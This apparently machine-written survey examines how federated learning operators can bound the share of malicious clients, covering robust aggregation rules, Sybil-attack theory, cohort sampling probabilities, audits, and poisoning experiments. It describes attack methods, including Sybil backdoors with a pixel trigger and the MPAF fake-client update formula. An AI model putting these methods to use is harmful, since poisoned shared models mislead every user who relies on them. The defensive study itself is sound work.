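# Bounding the share of malicious clients in federated learning: client identity, Sybil resistance and device attestation

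## What the attacker-fraction premise says

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner's machine, such as a phone or a hospital server, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes to a central server, which merges them into a shared model. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to Google in 2017. Google's Gboard keyboard uses it to predict the next word, Apple's Siri to recognise speech, and the Chinese bank WeBank to assess credit risk.

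The arrangement keeps data private, but it also stops the server from checking whether a participating machine, or client, trained honestly. A hostile client can send a made-up update that makes the model worse or plants a hidden behaviour in it, an attack known as poisoning. Researchers have built defences with mathematical proofs, which generally assume that the attacker controls less than some stated share of the clients. That share is the attacker fraction, and the assumption is the attacker-fraction premise. Whether it holds in a real system depends on who can join, how they join, and how much money or effort that takes.

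### One round of training

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes training as a series of rounds. In each round, the server picks a cohort from its pool of admitted clients and sends it the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client adjusts the parameters to fit its own data using stochastic gradient descent (many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error). It then subtracts the old parameters from the new ones to get its update. The server combines the updates with an aggregation rule, the simplest of which is an average, and adds the scaled result to the model. The next round starts with a fresh cohort.

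Federated learning can be cross-device or cross-silo. Cross-device learning runs on phones and other gadgets, from a few thousand to billions of them, and the server picks only a small fraction for each round, at most about 5,000. Cross-silo learning joins a few known organisations; *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) puts the range at two to a hundred, with every member expected to take part throughout. According to *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2025), only a fraction of phones is available at any one time, while organisational clients are usually reliable machines with plenty of resources.

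The premise can fail for different reasons in the two settings. In a group of ten hospitals, a single hostile member makes the attacker fraction 10 per cent, though the other nine know its name and have a contract with it. A hostile phone among a million adds almost nothing to the fraction, but the operator does not know who holds it or whether the same person holds ten thousand more.

### Why a robust rule needs a bound

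In the worst case, averaging tolerates no attackers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single attacker who knows the other updates can make any weighted average equal any value they choose. The attacker subtracts the others' combined contribution from the target value and scales up the remainder. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave in any way, including colluding with others.

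*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two replacements for the average that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest values and the same number of the lowest, then averages the rest.

Suppose five clients report on one parameter. Three honest ones send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two attackers send 100. The mean is 40.6. The median is 1.1, and it stays within the range of honest values as long as fewer than half the clients are attackers. If a third attacker replaces an honest client, the attackers can set the median to any number they choose. A trimmed mean can fail with fewer attackers if the operator trims too few values. With the original five clients, trimming two values from each end leaves 1.1, but trimming one leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 100,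 whose mean is about 34. Once the attackers outnumber the values trimmed at one end, at least one of their values enters the average, and nothing limits its size.

The median therefore needs no estimate of the attacker fraction as a setting, while the trimmed mean does. The median's guarantee still depends on the fraction, and the limit is stricter than "under half" because Yin and colleagues require the fraction plus two correction terms to stay below half. The corrections shrink with more clients and more data per client, but one of them grows with the number of parameters, so strictly the theorem covers only models with far fewer parameters than clients. In practice the rules do better than the theorem guarantees. In a test with 40 machines learning to read handwritten digits, two of which trained on falsified labels, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 76.8 per cent under plain averaging, against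 87.2 per cent with the median and 86.9 with the trimmed mean.

Multi-Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed as an extension of their rule Krum, scores each update as a whole. An update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients in the cohort and m is the number of attackers among them. The server sets aside the update with the lowest score, rescores the rest, and repeats until it has c updates to average. The proof requires n − c > 2m + 2, because every update set aside leaves the attackers a larger share of what remains. With 50 clients, the server can keep up to 27 updates if 10 clients are attackers and up to 7 if 20 are.

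The operator has to supply m, and setting it too low can let an attacker's update win even when attackers are well short of half. Suppose there are twelve clients: eight honest ones with updates near 0, three attackers who send 1,000, and a fourth who sends 100. With m set to 1, each score covers nine neighbours, so every honest client's nine must include an update at 1,000, which brings its score to about 1,010,000. The update at 100 is a little closer to those at 1,000, so it scores about 890,000 and wins. It would still win if the attackers' values were a million times larger. With m set correctly to 4, each score covers six neighbours, honest clients score close to zero, and the rule picks one of them. Blanchard and colleagues identified this kind of collusion in rules that measure distance to every other update, and setting m too low makes it possible again.

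A simpler version of Multi-Krum scores the updates once and keeps the best c. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is robust for any number of attackers under half. They also use a lower bound of m/(n − 2m) on the worst-case error of any rule, where m of the n clients are attackers. The error is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average, in units of the honest clients' variance. The bound is 0.125 at an attacker fraction of 10 per cent, 0.33 at 20, 2 at 40 and 4.5 at 45. At half, the worst-case error has no finite bound. The premise therefore matters below half too, because the unavoidable error grows with the attacker fraction.

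Newer methods still depend on the attacker-fraction premise. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026), the server learns how much weight to give each client. With 40 per cent attackers on an image task, the method reached 70.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.2 per cent for the best competing method. The paper's theorem still assumes that twice the number of attackers plus two is at most n, and one of the method's settings caps how many clients may receive any weight.

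### How an attacker gains clients

An attacker can gain a larger fraction of clients in three ways. The attacker can create fake clients, for instance by running phone emulators or scripts that imitate the app. The attacker can compromise clients, taking over real people's devices by renting an existing botnet or inserting hostile code into a popular app or software library. Or the attacker can be an insider, such as an employee of the app's developer, or a bank that joins a cross-silo group in good standing and then sends poisoned updates.

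In a Sybil attack, one entity joins under many identities, usually by creating clients, to gain more influence than one participant should have. John Douceur analysed the problem for peer-to-peer networks in 2002. An entity here is a real person, organisation or machine, and an identity is whatever it presents to the server. Server-side selection offers little protection by itself. In the life cycle that Li and colleagues describe, would-be participants declare what data and computing power they have, and the provider chooses among them based on those claims.

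An attacker needs more fake clients when the pool has more genuine ones. To reach a fraction a of a pool that already holds N genuine clients, the attacker must add N × a/(1 − a) fake ones. For example, 2,500 fake clients added to 10,000 genuine ones make up a fifth of the pool.

Shejwalkar and colleagues give the best-known argument that real attacker fractions are tiny. Academic work on attacks often assumes that the adversary holds up to 25 per cent of clients, which for an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, would mean controlling 250 million Android devices. They find that when 1 per cent of clients are malicious, even simple defences keep the loss of accuracy under one percentage point in most settings. Their argument about compromised phones is strong, but they also assume that the operator has already dealt with Sybil attacks, and remark that a provider facing millions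 of fake accounts should fix its attestation before deploying federated learning. Their conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, which needs its own evidence. They treat insiders separately. An insider could more plausibly reach double-digit percentages, but would probably also control the server, and no aggregation rule helps against a hostile server.

### The premise as four claims

Safety engineers use assurance arguments to show that a system meets a condition nobody can observe directly. An assurance argument states a claim, gives the evidence for it, and lists the defeaters, which are the facts that would make the claim false or the evidence worthless. Suppose the claim is that attackers control under 5 per cent of the pool, and the evidence is that every client passed a check showing it to be a real phone. A police report of a warehouse with 100,000 phones enrolled in the service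 would contradict the claim. A leaked signing key that lets anyone fake the check would make the evidence worthless, though the claim could still be true.

The premise as usually stated combines four claims, which need separate treatment because evidence that settles one often has no bearing on another.

1. Genuineness: each client is a genuine device or organisation. An emulator that passes for a phone defeats it. Device attestation, in which a key held in the device's hardware signs a statement about the device and its software, addresses this claim among phones, and ordinary legal identity checks do so among organisations.

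2. Separate owners: different clients belong to different entities. A rack of bought phones defeats it, even though every phone in the rack is genuine. Enrolment checks and rate limits, which make each further identity cost the attacker something, address this claim, as does the search for suspiciously similar updates in defences such as FoolsGold.

3. Low compromise: attackers have taken over few of the genuine clients. Malware defeats it, as does an owner who rents out a phone to the attacker or an insider who ships a hostile version of the app. Security patches, malware scanning and attestation of the running software address this claim among phones, and contracts and professional maintenance address it among organisations.

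4. Sampling: a low attacker share in the pool gives a low share in each cohort. An unlucky or skewed draw defeats it. Random selection by the server, with a large enough cohort, addresses this claim.

The attacker's share of the pool is at most the sum of the first three shares: fake clients, genuine clients held by hostile owners, and compromised clients. If separate evidence bounded these at 2, 3 and 1 per cent, the attacker's share would be at most 6 per cent. This bound requires evidence on all three, so an operator with excellent evidence on fakes but none on ownership has no bound.

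A low rate of device compromise does not rule out attacks that feed false data to an unmodified app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such an attacker need not break into the phone, so even a perfect report on the device's software would not reveal the attack.

### From pool to cohort

The aggregation rule works on the cohort, which can contain a much larger fraction of attackers than the pool. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) starts with the extreme case of one client per round. An attacker drawn even once then has full control, so with 1 per cent attackers the chance of getting through 500 rounds without drawing one is (0.99)^500, under 1 per cent. Larger cohorts help, but the risk can remain high. If attackers hold 20 per cent of a large pool, a cohort of ten contains six or more of them about once in 157 rounds, and the chance of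 this happening at least once in 500 rounds is 96 per cent.

Allouah and colleagues derive how large the cohort must be. For a pool share a, T rounds and a wanted probability p that attackers stay under half in every round, it is enough to draw

2 ln(4T/(1 − p)) / ln(1/(4a(1 − a))) + 2

clients, rounding the fraction up. For 500 rounds and 99 per cent confidence, this gives 26 clients at a pool share of 10 per cent, 57 at 20, 143 at 30 and about 600 at 40. A matching lower bound shows that uniform random sampling cannot do better than this by more than a constant factor. In their experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them hostile, training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 per round.

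The aggregation rule also has to tolerate a larger share of attackers than the pool contains. With 15 attackers among 150 clients and cohorts of 26, it has to withstand 11 attackers, or 42 per cent of the cohort, to cover the rounds out of 500 in which the cohort includes unusually many attackers. Trimming 10 per cent from each end to match the attackers' share of the pool is therefore too little.

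Shejwalkar and colleagues found that cohort size made no noticeable difference to attacks on robust rules. There is no contradiction, because they tested a pool in which 1 per cent of clients were malicious. At that level a cohort of 25 practically never has a hostile majority, so the sampling claim is easy to meet. It becomes hard to meet only as the other three claims weaken.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) has the server store every client's last contribution and aggregate the stored contributions together with the fresh ones. The attackers' share of what is aggregated then matches their share of the whole pool, even when they dominate a round's cohort. With 20 per cent attackers and 10 per cent of clients taking part in each round, the method kept training stable where existing ones failed. The server must store one vector per client, each as long as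 the model, which is modest for fifty clients but a very large amount of storage for fifty million phones. It must also see each contribution separately, which standard secure aggregation prevents. Many privacy-minded systems use this cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates, and it rules out the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum for the same reason.

All of these calculations assume that every client in the pool is equally likely to be drawn, which is doubtful for phones. A real phone is often offline or busy, while a fake client can always be available. If genuine phones are available 5 per cent of the time and the attacker's clients always are, an attacker with 1 per cent of the pool controls 17 per cent of the clients the server can choose from.

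## What can be proved about counting identities

Every calculation about cohorts starts from the attacker's share of the pool, which depends on how many identities one attacker can enrol. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, proved that a system without a trusted authority cannot usefully limit that number, except under assumptions that no large system meets. Later researchers have tried to replace the authority by requiring each identity to use up some resource, or by mapping who trusts whom. An operator can also inspect a random sample of clients and work out how many hostile clients the sample could have missed.

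### Testing identities directly

In Douceur's model, entities share a network that delivers every message to all of them within a fixed time. Honest entities follow the rules and present one identity each, while faulty ones can do anything their resources allow, including presenting many identities. One honest entity, called the local entity, decides which identities to accept. An identity can be a short fingerprint of a cryptographic key. Nobody else can forge that identity, but anyone can make a new one.

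The network in the model is more reliable than any real one, because honest messages always arrive and nobody can flood it. This makes the negative results stronger, since an attack that succeeds there would also succeed on the internet. Douceur excludes direct cables between entities because a cable to a known machine already identifies it.

With no authority to ask, a newcomer can directly prove that two identities belong to different entities only by completing a task that one entity could not manage alone. The local entity therefore sets a test that uses up a resource. To test communication, it can accept only replies that arrive within a short time. To test storage, it can make each identity store a large block of unique data and then ask for random excerpts. To test computation, it can send a random number y and require the newcomer to find x and z such that a hash of x, y and z ends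 in a given number of zeros. The newcomer can solve this only by trial and error, and each additional zero doubles the expected work, while checking an answer takes one step.

Douceur proved in his first lemma that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can present ρ identities, rounded down. The weakest participant must be able to pass the identity test, so ρ times its resources are enough to pass ρ times. If a service supports phones that are 40 times slower than the attacker's laptop, the laptop can pose as 40 phones.

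By the second lemma, a single attacker can present any number of identities if the local entity does not test them all at the same time. The attacker solves a puzzle, enrols, then solves the next one on the same machine. With a one-minute puzzle and enrolment open all day, even the weakest machine can add 1,440 identities a day. Storage tests partly avoid the problem, because the local entity can keep asking for new excerpts and expel any identity that has deleted its data. But to work, the test has to fill most of a participant's disk, which leaves an honest participant little room for anything else.

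### Letting identities vouch for each other

A system could instead accept a newcomer when q existing members vouch for it. Douceur's third lemma says that a group of attackers can then create unlimited identities if the group has at least q members, or if its combined resources at least equal those of q minimally capable machines plus one more for each attacker. In the first case, the attackers vouch for identities they make up. In the second, each attacker first passes the direct test as many times as its resources allow. Rounding down to a whole number of identities loses less than one per attacker, so the extra machines cover the loss and the group still gets q identities, which can vouch for all the others. If q is five, three attackers need only the combined resources of eight minimally capable machines.

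The fourth lemma covers a system in which the vouchers are honest but test newcomers at different times. Even the weakest possible attacker can then obtain as many identities as there are separate groups of q honest members. It passes one group's tests under one name, then another group's under another name, so each name has q honest vouchers. With 100 honest members and q = 5, one such attacker can obtain 20 identities.

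By Douceur's ratio, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty entities if each of them can present g identities. For example, an aggregation rule that withstands 20 per cent hostile clients withstands only 2 per cent hostile people if each of them can enrol ten clients. This ratio is slightly low because the extra identities also enlarge the total. The exact figure is φ/(φ + g(1 − φ)), or 2.4 per cent here.

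Avoiding all four problems would require that all entities have nearly the same resources, that they all test all newcomers at the same moment, and that the quorum exceed the number of faulty entities in the whole system. Douceur argues that designers of a large distributed system can neither justify assuming these conditions nor make the system meet them. Phones in a federated pool fail the first two, because they range from slow to very fast and come online at different times.

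### What an authority has to know

Douceur's solution is a "logically centralized" authority, a trusted source that can vouch that each identity matches one entity, even if many computers do the work. The authority may be explicit, such as the certification agency VeriSign, or implicit. CFS, a cooperative storage system, named its machines partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on ICANN, which oversees the allocation of those addresses. The EMBASSY platform relied on keys built into hardware, as device attestation does today.

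Implicit authorities can fail without anyone noticing. Douceur warned that a planned privacy feature of IPv6 would undo much of the central address allocation that CFS depended on, so CFS could lose its protection without any change to CFS itself.

A federated learning server runs its own enrolment, which removes the weaknesses of vouching but does not make it such an authority, because it still does not know who is applying. If it admits anyone who installs the app, it is in the position of Douceur's local entity and has no authority to consult. If it checks a key in each phone's hardware, it relies on the manufacturer, who can confirm that the client is one device but not that its owner has only one. The number g in Douceur's ratio is then the number of phones a person can get. A hospital consortium is better placed, because its members sign contracts as legal entities and an outsider cannot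 easily create several hospitals.

### Replacing the authority with a cost

Cryptocurrencies popularized one alternative, which is to let anyone join but make every identity keep consuming a resource. *Proof of Work Without All the Work* (2017), by Gupta, Saia and Young, describes an algorithm of this kind that handles reused machines. Each newcomer solves a puzzle on entry, but only the "purge" keeps the number of fakes down. Once membership has changed by a third since the last purge, every identity must solve a new puzzle at the same time, and the system removes those that fail. The paper proves that an attacker with at most a sixth of the total computing power always holds under half of the identities.

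The honest members' total spending in that scheme rises in proportion to the attacker's. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) presents its successor, ERGO, which forces an attacker to spend much more than the honest members. ERGO estimates how often honest newcomers arrive, and requires each newcomer to spend 1 unit plus 1 for every identity that joined in the time one honest arrival usually takes. If 1,000 fake identities join within that time, they spend 1 + 2 + … + 1,000, or about 500,000 units. An honest newcomer who arrives just after them spends about 1,000. In general, what honest newcomers spend to join grows with the square root of what the attacker spends.

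ERGO purges whenever arrivals and departures together exceed an eleventh of the membership. An attacker with at most 1/18 of the resources holds at most 1/18 of the identities just after a purge. Even if every change before the next purge is the attacker adding an identity, its share reaches only about 13 per cent, below the proven limit of a sixth. In simulations with data from real networks, ERGO used up to 100 times fewer resources than earlier defences.

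The cost theorem is loose. It includes a factor of α⁶β⁴, where α measures how much the honest arrival rate can change from one period to the next and β measures how bursty arrivals are within a period. If both equal 2, the factor is 1,024. The theorem shows how cost grows, but an operator could not use it to set a budget.

ERGO's basic version has one server in charge of membership, as federated learning does, but there are two obstacles to using it there. A purge gives every member one short round to answer, so a phone that is switched off then would lose its place. The guarantee also replaces the assumption about the attacker's share of clients with one about its share of resources, which could be harder to defend when the honest clients are phones. If a rented server solves puzzles 1,000 times faster than a phone, a million phones have the computing power of 1,000 servers, and an attacker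 who rents 59 has more than 1/18 of the total.

Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, study which resources let influence concentrate. They consider the smallest total outlay that gives an attacker the influence of s participants for T periods. If people can split a resource, move it between identities and reuse it from one period to the next, and influence depends only on the total held, an attacker can buy s minimum shares once and keep them. The cost per participant per period then falls towards zero as T grows. Computing hardware and money both fit this description. Lido, a service that pools deposits on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, held about 30 per cent of all deposits in 2023. By the paper's estimate, its roughly 300,000 participating identities needed a one-time deposit totalling 9.6 million ether, whether they stayed for a day or a year.

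The paper contrasts these with resources that have a fixed maximum per participant, cannot move between identities and expire after each period. Holding the influence of s participants for T periods then takes at least s × T minimum shares. Maleki and colleagues give as examples people responding in real time and activity tied to a particular device. An attacker with m devices facing n honest ones gets a share of m/(m + n), however many identities it claims. With 50 devices against 200, the share is 20 per cent whether the attacker claims 400 identities or 1,000. Maleki and colleagues add that a rate limit on accounts achieves little if the attacker can open more accounts.

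The impossibility result concerns only time and does not make extra identities free. Even with a reusable resource, the one-off purchase still grows in proportion to s. The favourable result for devices is also less firm than the theorem suggests, because a phone is durable and its owner pays for it once. The paper counts hardware as a one-off purchase and attestations as a recurring one, but an attestation from a phone the attacker already owns costs almost nothing. A rack of phones therefore has a price per identity but very little recurring cost. The paper acknowledges that no deployment enforces these limits perfectly and that it leaves out secondary markets for credentials. For federated learning, binding clients to devices is useful because the attacker's number of devices then matters instead of its number of accounts.

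### Friendships as evidence

Another group of defences uses relationships that are hard to fake in bulk. These defences treat identities as points in a graph, with a line between any two that trust each other. An attacker can draw any number of lines among its fakes, but a line to an honest person, called an attack edge, requires that person's trust. If many fakes connect to the honest part of the graph through few attack edges, the graph has a bottleneck between the two parts.

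SybilGuard, which Yu, Gibbons and colleagues review in *SybilLimit*, uses random routes to exploit the bottleneck. Each member fixes a random pairing between incoming and outgoing lines, so any two routes that cross the same line in the same direction follow the same path from then on. Even routes from a thousand fakes therefore follow one path among the honest members if they leave through the same attack edge. Members along each route record keys but have room for only one key per route, so the number of fakes that can register through each attack edge is at most the route length. An honest member accepts a newcomer only if their routes cross and the newcomer's key is on record at the crossing.

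This works only if honest routes cross reliably. They do if the graph is "fast mixing", meaning that a short random walk can end up almost anywhere regardless of where it began. In a simulated network of a million honest members, SybilGuard accepted about 2,000 fakes per attack edge, and its guarantee no longer held above about 15,000 attack edges. SybilLimit, the improved protocol, accepted about 10 per edge and kept its guarantee up to about 100,000 edges. For fakes to outnumber honest members, an attacker would need 500 real trust relationships under SybilGuard and nearly 100,000 under SybilLimit. Yu and colleagues also tested data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science authors, and found that random walks mixed well within 10 to 20 steps.

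These guarantees depend on the number of attack edges, which evidence from a real network suggests can be very large. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) examined fake accounts on the social network Renren, including 100,000 that its detector found and 560,000 that Renren had identified by earlier methods. More than 70 per cent were linked only to ordinary users, so the bottleneck was missing. A limit of ten fakes per attack edge gives no protection when each fake creates its own attack edges.

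*Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (Isenmann, 2025) examines Ğ1, a deployed currency that pays every member a basic income and relies on vouching to prevent people from joining twice. A newcomer needs certifications from five members, each of whom can certify at most 100 people, and must be within five steps of 80 per cent of the well-connected members. Five colluding members meet the quorum, which in Douceur's model gives them unlimited identities. Ğ1's other rules limit the number of fake identities, but in the worst case that limit is about 20 billion for a network of 2,590 members.

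That worst case requires all the well-connected members to have certified the attackers. Isenmann therefore also ran a simple attack on the real 2020 graph, starting from 100,000 random groups of five. A typical group could create about 100 fake identities, or 3.7 per cent of the enlarged membership. A few groups reached about 1,500, or 37 per cent. Isenmann describes the attack as inefficient, so a better one could create more, but the analysis also ignores waiting periods that would slow an attacker down.

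Federated learning rarely has a graph to which such rules could apply. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) explains that each client connects only to the server, so the graph is a star and a fake client occupies the same position as a real one. In decentralised learning, participants exchange models directly with neighbours, so attack edges do exist, but a connection between two computers doesn't imply trust between people, and an attacker can create one at will. An operator could import friendships from elsewhere, such as users' contact lists, but that would mean collecting sensitive data, which federated learning is meant to avoid. The paper also notes that invitation systems slow adoption, which matters for training that runs unnoticed in the background.

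### How many fakes make a given fraction

None of these methods gives a federated operator a proven limit on the number of fakes, so the next best thing is to know how many the attacker would need. With h honest clients in the pool, the dilution formula gives the number s of fakes that make up a fraction α:

s = αh/(1 − α)

With 3,400 honest clients and a target of 30 per cent, s is 1,457.1, so the attacker needs 1,458 fakes. The number of fakes needed rises faster than the attacker's share, because each new fake also adds to the total number of clients. Reaching 10 per cent takes 378 fakes, while going from 40 to 50 per cent takes more than 1,100.

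The operator should set h to the number of honest clients that are actually available. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) gives the attacker's expected share when hostile and honest clients take part at different rates. If honest clients are available a fraction p of the time and fake clients are always available, its expression is equivalent to replacing h with ph in the dilution formula. The table shows the effect for 3,400 honest clients.

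| Target attacker fraction | Fakes needed if honest clients are always available | Fakes needed if honest clients are available 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 179 | 18 |
| 10% | 378 | 38 |
| 20% | 850 | 85 |
| 30% | 1,458 | 146 |
| 50% | 3,400 | 340 |

An operator who reports only the number of enrolled clients can therefore overstate the difficulty of an attack tenfold. By the same formula, if an enrolment check limits an attacker to 100 fakes and 3,400 honest clients are available, the fraction of fakes cannot exceed 100/3,500, or 2.9 per cent. Such a limit helps large services most, because the same number of fakes is a smaller share of their clients.

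### How often a cohort exceeds the threshold

Even a correct figure for the pool leaves the luck of the draw. If attackers hold a fraction q of a large pool and the server picks k clients at random, the chance of exactly i attackers in the cohort follows the binomial distribution:

P(i) = C(k, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ⁱ

Here C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from k. Suppose 10 per cent of the client pool are attackers, each cohort has 50 clients, and the aggregation rule tolerates up to 20 per cent, or ten attackers. Summing the terms from i = 11 to 50 gives a 0.94 per cent chance that a round exceeds the threshold, even though the attackers' share of the pool is only half of what the rule tolerates. If the rule already fails at ten attackers, the chance of failure is 2.5 per cent, so it matters whether a paper's threshold means "at most" or "less than".

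For a small pool, the exact form is the hypergeometric distribution, because the server cannot pick the same client twice. With f attackers among N clients,

P(i) = C(f, i) × C(N − f, k − i) / C(N, k)

If the pool has 200 clients and 20 are attackers, a cohort of 50 has a 0.24 per cent chance of containing more than ten attackers. The simpler binomial formula is safe to use here because it overestimates that probability, by a factor of about four.

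Small chances per round add up. If P is the chance that one round exceeds the threshold, and rounds are independent, the chance that at least one of W rounds does so is 1 − (1 − P)ᵂ. For the cohorts of 50 from a large pool, this is 99 per cent over 500 rounds, with nearly five bad rounds expected. An operator who wants none needs larger cohorts. Allouah and colleagues prove a condition that covers any threshold x, not just a half. The cohort is large enough if it has at least ln(T/(1 − p))/D clients, where T is the number of rounds, p is the wanted probability of no bad round, a is the attackers' share of the pool, and

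D = x ln(x/a) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − a))

D measures how far the threshold lies from the pool's share. For a threshold of 20 per cent, a pool share of 10 per cent, 500 rounds and 99 per cent confidence, a cohort of 245 clients is enough. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 per cent raises the requirement from 26 clients to 245. Larger cohorts also reduce the error that attackers can cause while staying under the threshold, but only up to a point. Allouah and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 clients, 20 per cent of them hostile, sampling about 20 per cent of clients per round already brings this error to the best achievable order of magnitude.

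The proof does not hold for a round in which the share of hostile clients exceeds the threshold, but such a round need not ruin the model. Maric and Abbas make this distinction and measure the effect in a simulation with 200 clients and the median as the aggregation rule. Fifteen per cent of the clients were hostile and reversed the sign of their updates. When each client took part in 30 per cent of rounds, the error fell below 0.001. At 3 per cent participation, or about six clients per round, it stayed near 0.01. Skipping every round with fewer than eight clients removed the damage but slowed training. Holding updates until eight had arrived removed the damage without slowing training.

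Their results also show that smaller cohorts are not always riskier. With the same 15 per cent of attackers and a threshold of 33 per cent, one attacker among three clients is too many, and at least one appears in 39 per cent of rounds. With four clients it takes two attackers to exceed the threshold, which happens in only 11 per cent of rounds. Because rounding matters so much at this size, operators with very small cohorts should calculate the exact figure for each size they use.

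Researchers disagree about which of two responses to bad rounds is practical. Otsuka and colleagues object that the method of Allouah and colleagues needs cohorts too large for efficient communication and fails against attackers who hide a small, steady push within the normal variation between honest updates. Malinovsky and colleagues instead limit how far any one round can move the model, so their method tolerates even a round with a hostile majority. Otsuka and colleagues object that this method needs very large batches of data, or each client's complete data set, at some steps. Allouah and colleagues add that the error it leaves can be large when clients have a lot of data.

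All these probabilities assume that attackers take part at random. Maric and Abbas point out that an attacker can stay away from busy rounds and send all its clients to rounds with few participants. Against such an attacker, the binomial figure no longer estimates the risk, and the operator needs a minimum cohort size and a server that itself selects clients at random from those already waiting.

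### What clean audits prove

An operator can also audit m clients picked at random from the pool, for instance by confirming that a real person with a normal phone is behind each one. If a fraction q of the pool is hostile and audits always detect hostile clients, the chance that all m audits come out clean is (1 − q)ᵐ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest q consistent with m clean audits at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 3/m because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

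A bound of 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 clean audits, and a bound of 0.1 per cent about 3,000. The size of the pool barely matters once the pool is much larger than the sample, so 3,000 clean audits give almost the same bound for a million clients as for a billion. If one of the 3,000 audited clients is hostile, the upper bound rises to 0.16 per cent, and if two are, it rises to 0.21 per cent.

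Real audits miss some hostile clients. If an audit detects a hostile client with probability d, each audit has a d × q chance of finding one, and the bound becomes 3/(dm). The 0.1 per cent bound then needs 6,000 clean audits if d is 50 per cent, and 30,000 if d is 10 per cent. If the audit cannot recognise a certain kind of attacker, d is zero for that kind and no number of audits can bound its share. For example, an audit that checks whether a client is a genuine phone would pass every device in a rack of 1,458 genuine phones.

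The operator can estimate d by planting its own fakes and counting how many the auditors catch. If they catch 20 out of 20, d is at least 86 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Combining that with 3,000 clean audits gives a bound of about 0.12 per cent, which holds with only 90 per cent confidence because either estimate could be wrong. The estimate of d also depends on the planted fakes resembling the real attacker's, and the attacker may use kinds of fake that the operator hasn't thought of.

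Detecting one owner behind many clients takes more audits, because the auditor must find at least two clients with the same owner. If one person controls a fraction α of the pool, m audits pick on average αm of that person's clients, and the chance of picking two or more reaches 95 per cent when αm is about 4.74. Ruling out a single owner with 0.1 per cent of the pool therefore takes about 4,750 audits instead of 3,000, and each audit must establish who owns the client.

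Clients that don't respond and clients that join after an audit can both weaken the bound. If 300 of 3,000 selected clients never respond, the operator has to allow for all of them being hostile, so the bound cannot be better than about 10 per cent. Suppose instead that audits of a pool of 100,000 clients give a bound of 0.1 per cent, or about 100 attackers. If 10,000 new clients join the following month and nobody audits them, the attacker's share could be as high as 9.2 per cent.

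## Experiments that poison models with fake clients

An audit can at best put an upper bound on the attacker's share of the client pool. How low that bound must be depends on how much damage a given share can do. To measure that damage, researchers train a model with a chosen share of malicious clients, record the loss of accuracy, and repeat with a larger share. The damage varies with the data, the aggregation rule and the attacker's knowledge.

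### Ten clients with one digit each

Early papers on federated learning mentioned Sybil attacks only in passing. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) tested them directly, assuming that the service has no account or device checks or that the attacker can get around them. Ten honest clients, each holding images of just one digit, trained a small classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The attacker added up to nine Sybils, all holding the same images of the digit 1 labelled as 7s. The attack rate was the share of 1s in the test set that the trained model classified as 7s.

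Under plain averaging, the attack rate rose sharply once the Sybils outnumbered the honest clients that held 1s. Only one honest client held them, so two Sybils were enough, although they made up just 2 of the 12 clients (17 per cent). An attacker's share of all clients can therefore greatly understate its influence over a class of data that few clients hold. In a separate backdoor attack, the Sybils added a white pixel to the corner of their images and labelled them all as 7s, so that the model would classify any image with that pixel as a 7.

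Two robust rules, the median and the trimmed mean, failed as the number of Sybils grew, although even nine Sybils were a minority, at 47 per cent of clients. A third, Multi-Krum, did especially badly, even with its setting matched to the true number of Sybils. It selects updates that lie close together. Sybils with identical data send similar updates, while honest clients with different digits send very different ones, so Multi-Krum threw out honest clients. Fung and colleagues responded with FoolsGold, which penalises similar updates.

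They also described training inflation, an attack that makes training use more resources. An operator may stop training once the error or the size of the updates levels off, so an attacker can prolong training by continuing to disturb the model. In their test, ten honest clients each held a uniform sample of all the digits, and the server used Multi-Krum set for two attackers. An attacker with five Sybils could prolong training indefinitely, or hide the attack by gradually shrinking the Sybils' updates so that the model settled when the attacker chose. Multi-Krum prevented the attack when it was set for more attackers than there were Sybils.

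### Fake clients with no data

Fung and colleagues gave their Sybils real digits to train on. Someone who starts a hundred phone emulators usually has no such data, and sees nothing of the system except the model that the server sends out. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, designed an attack for this situation. The attacker picks a base model w′ with random parameters, which does no better than guessing. In every round, each fake client that receives the current model w sends back

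λ(w′ − w)

The subtraction gives the direction from the current model to the random one, and the factor λ, a million by default, exaggerates it.

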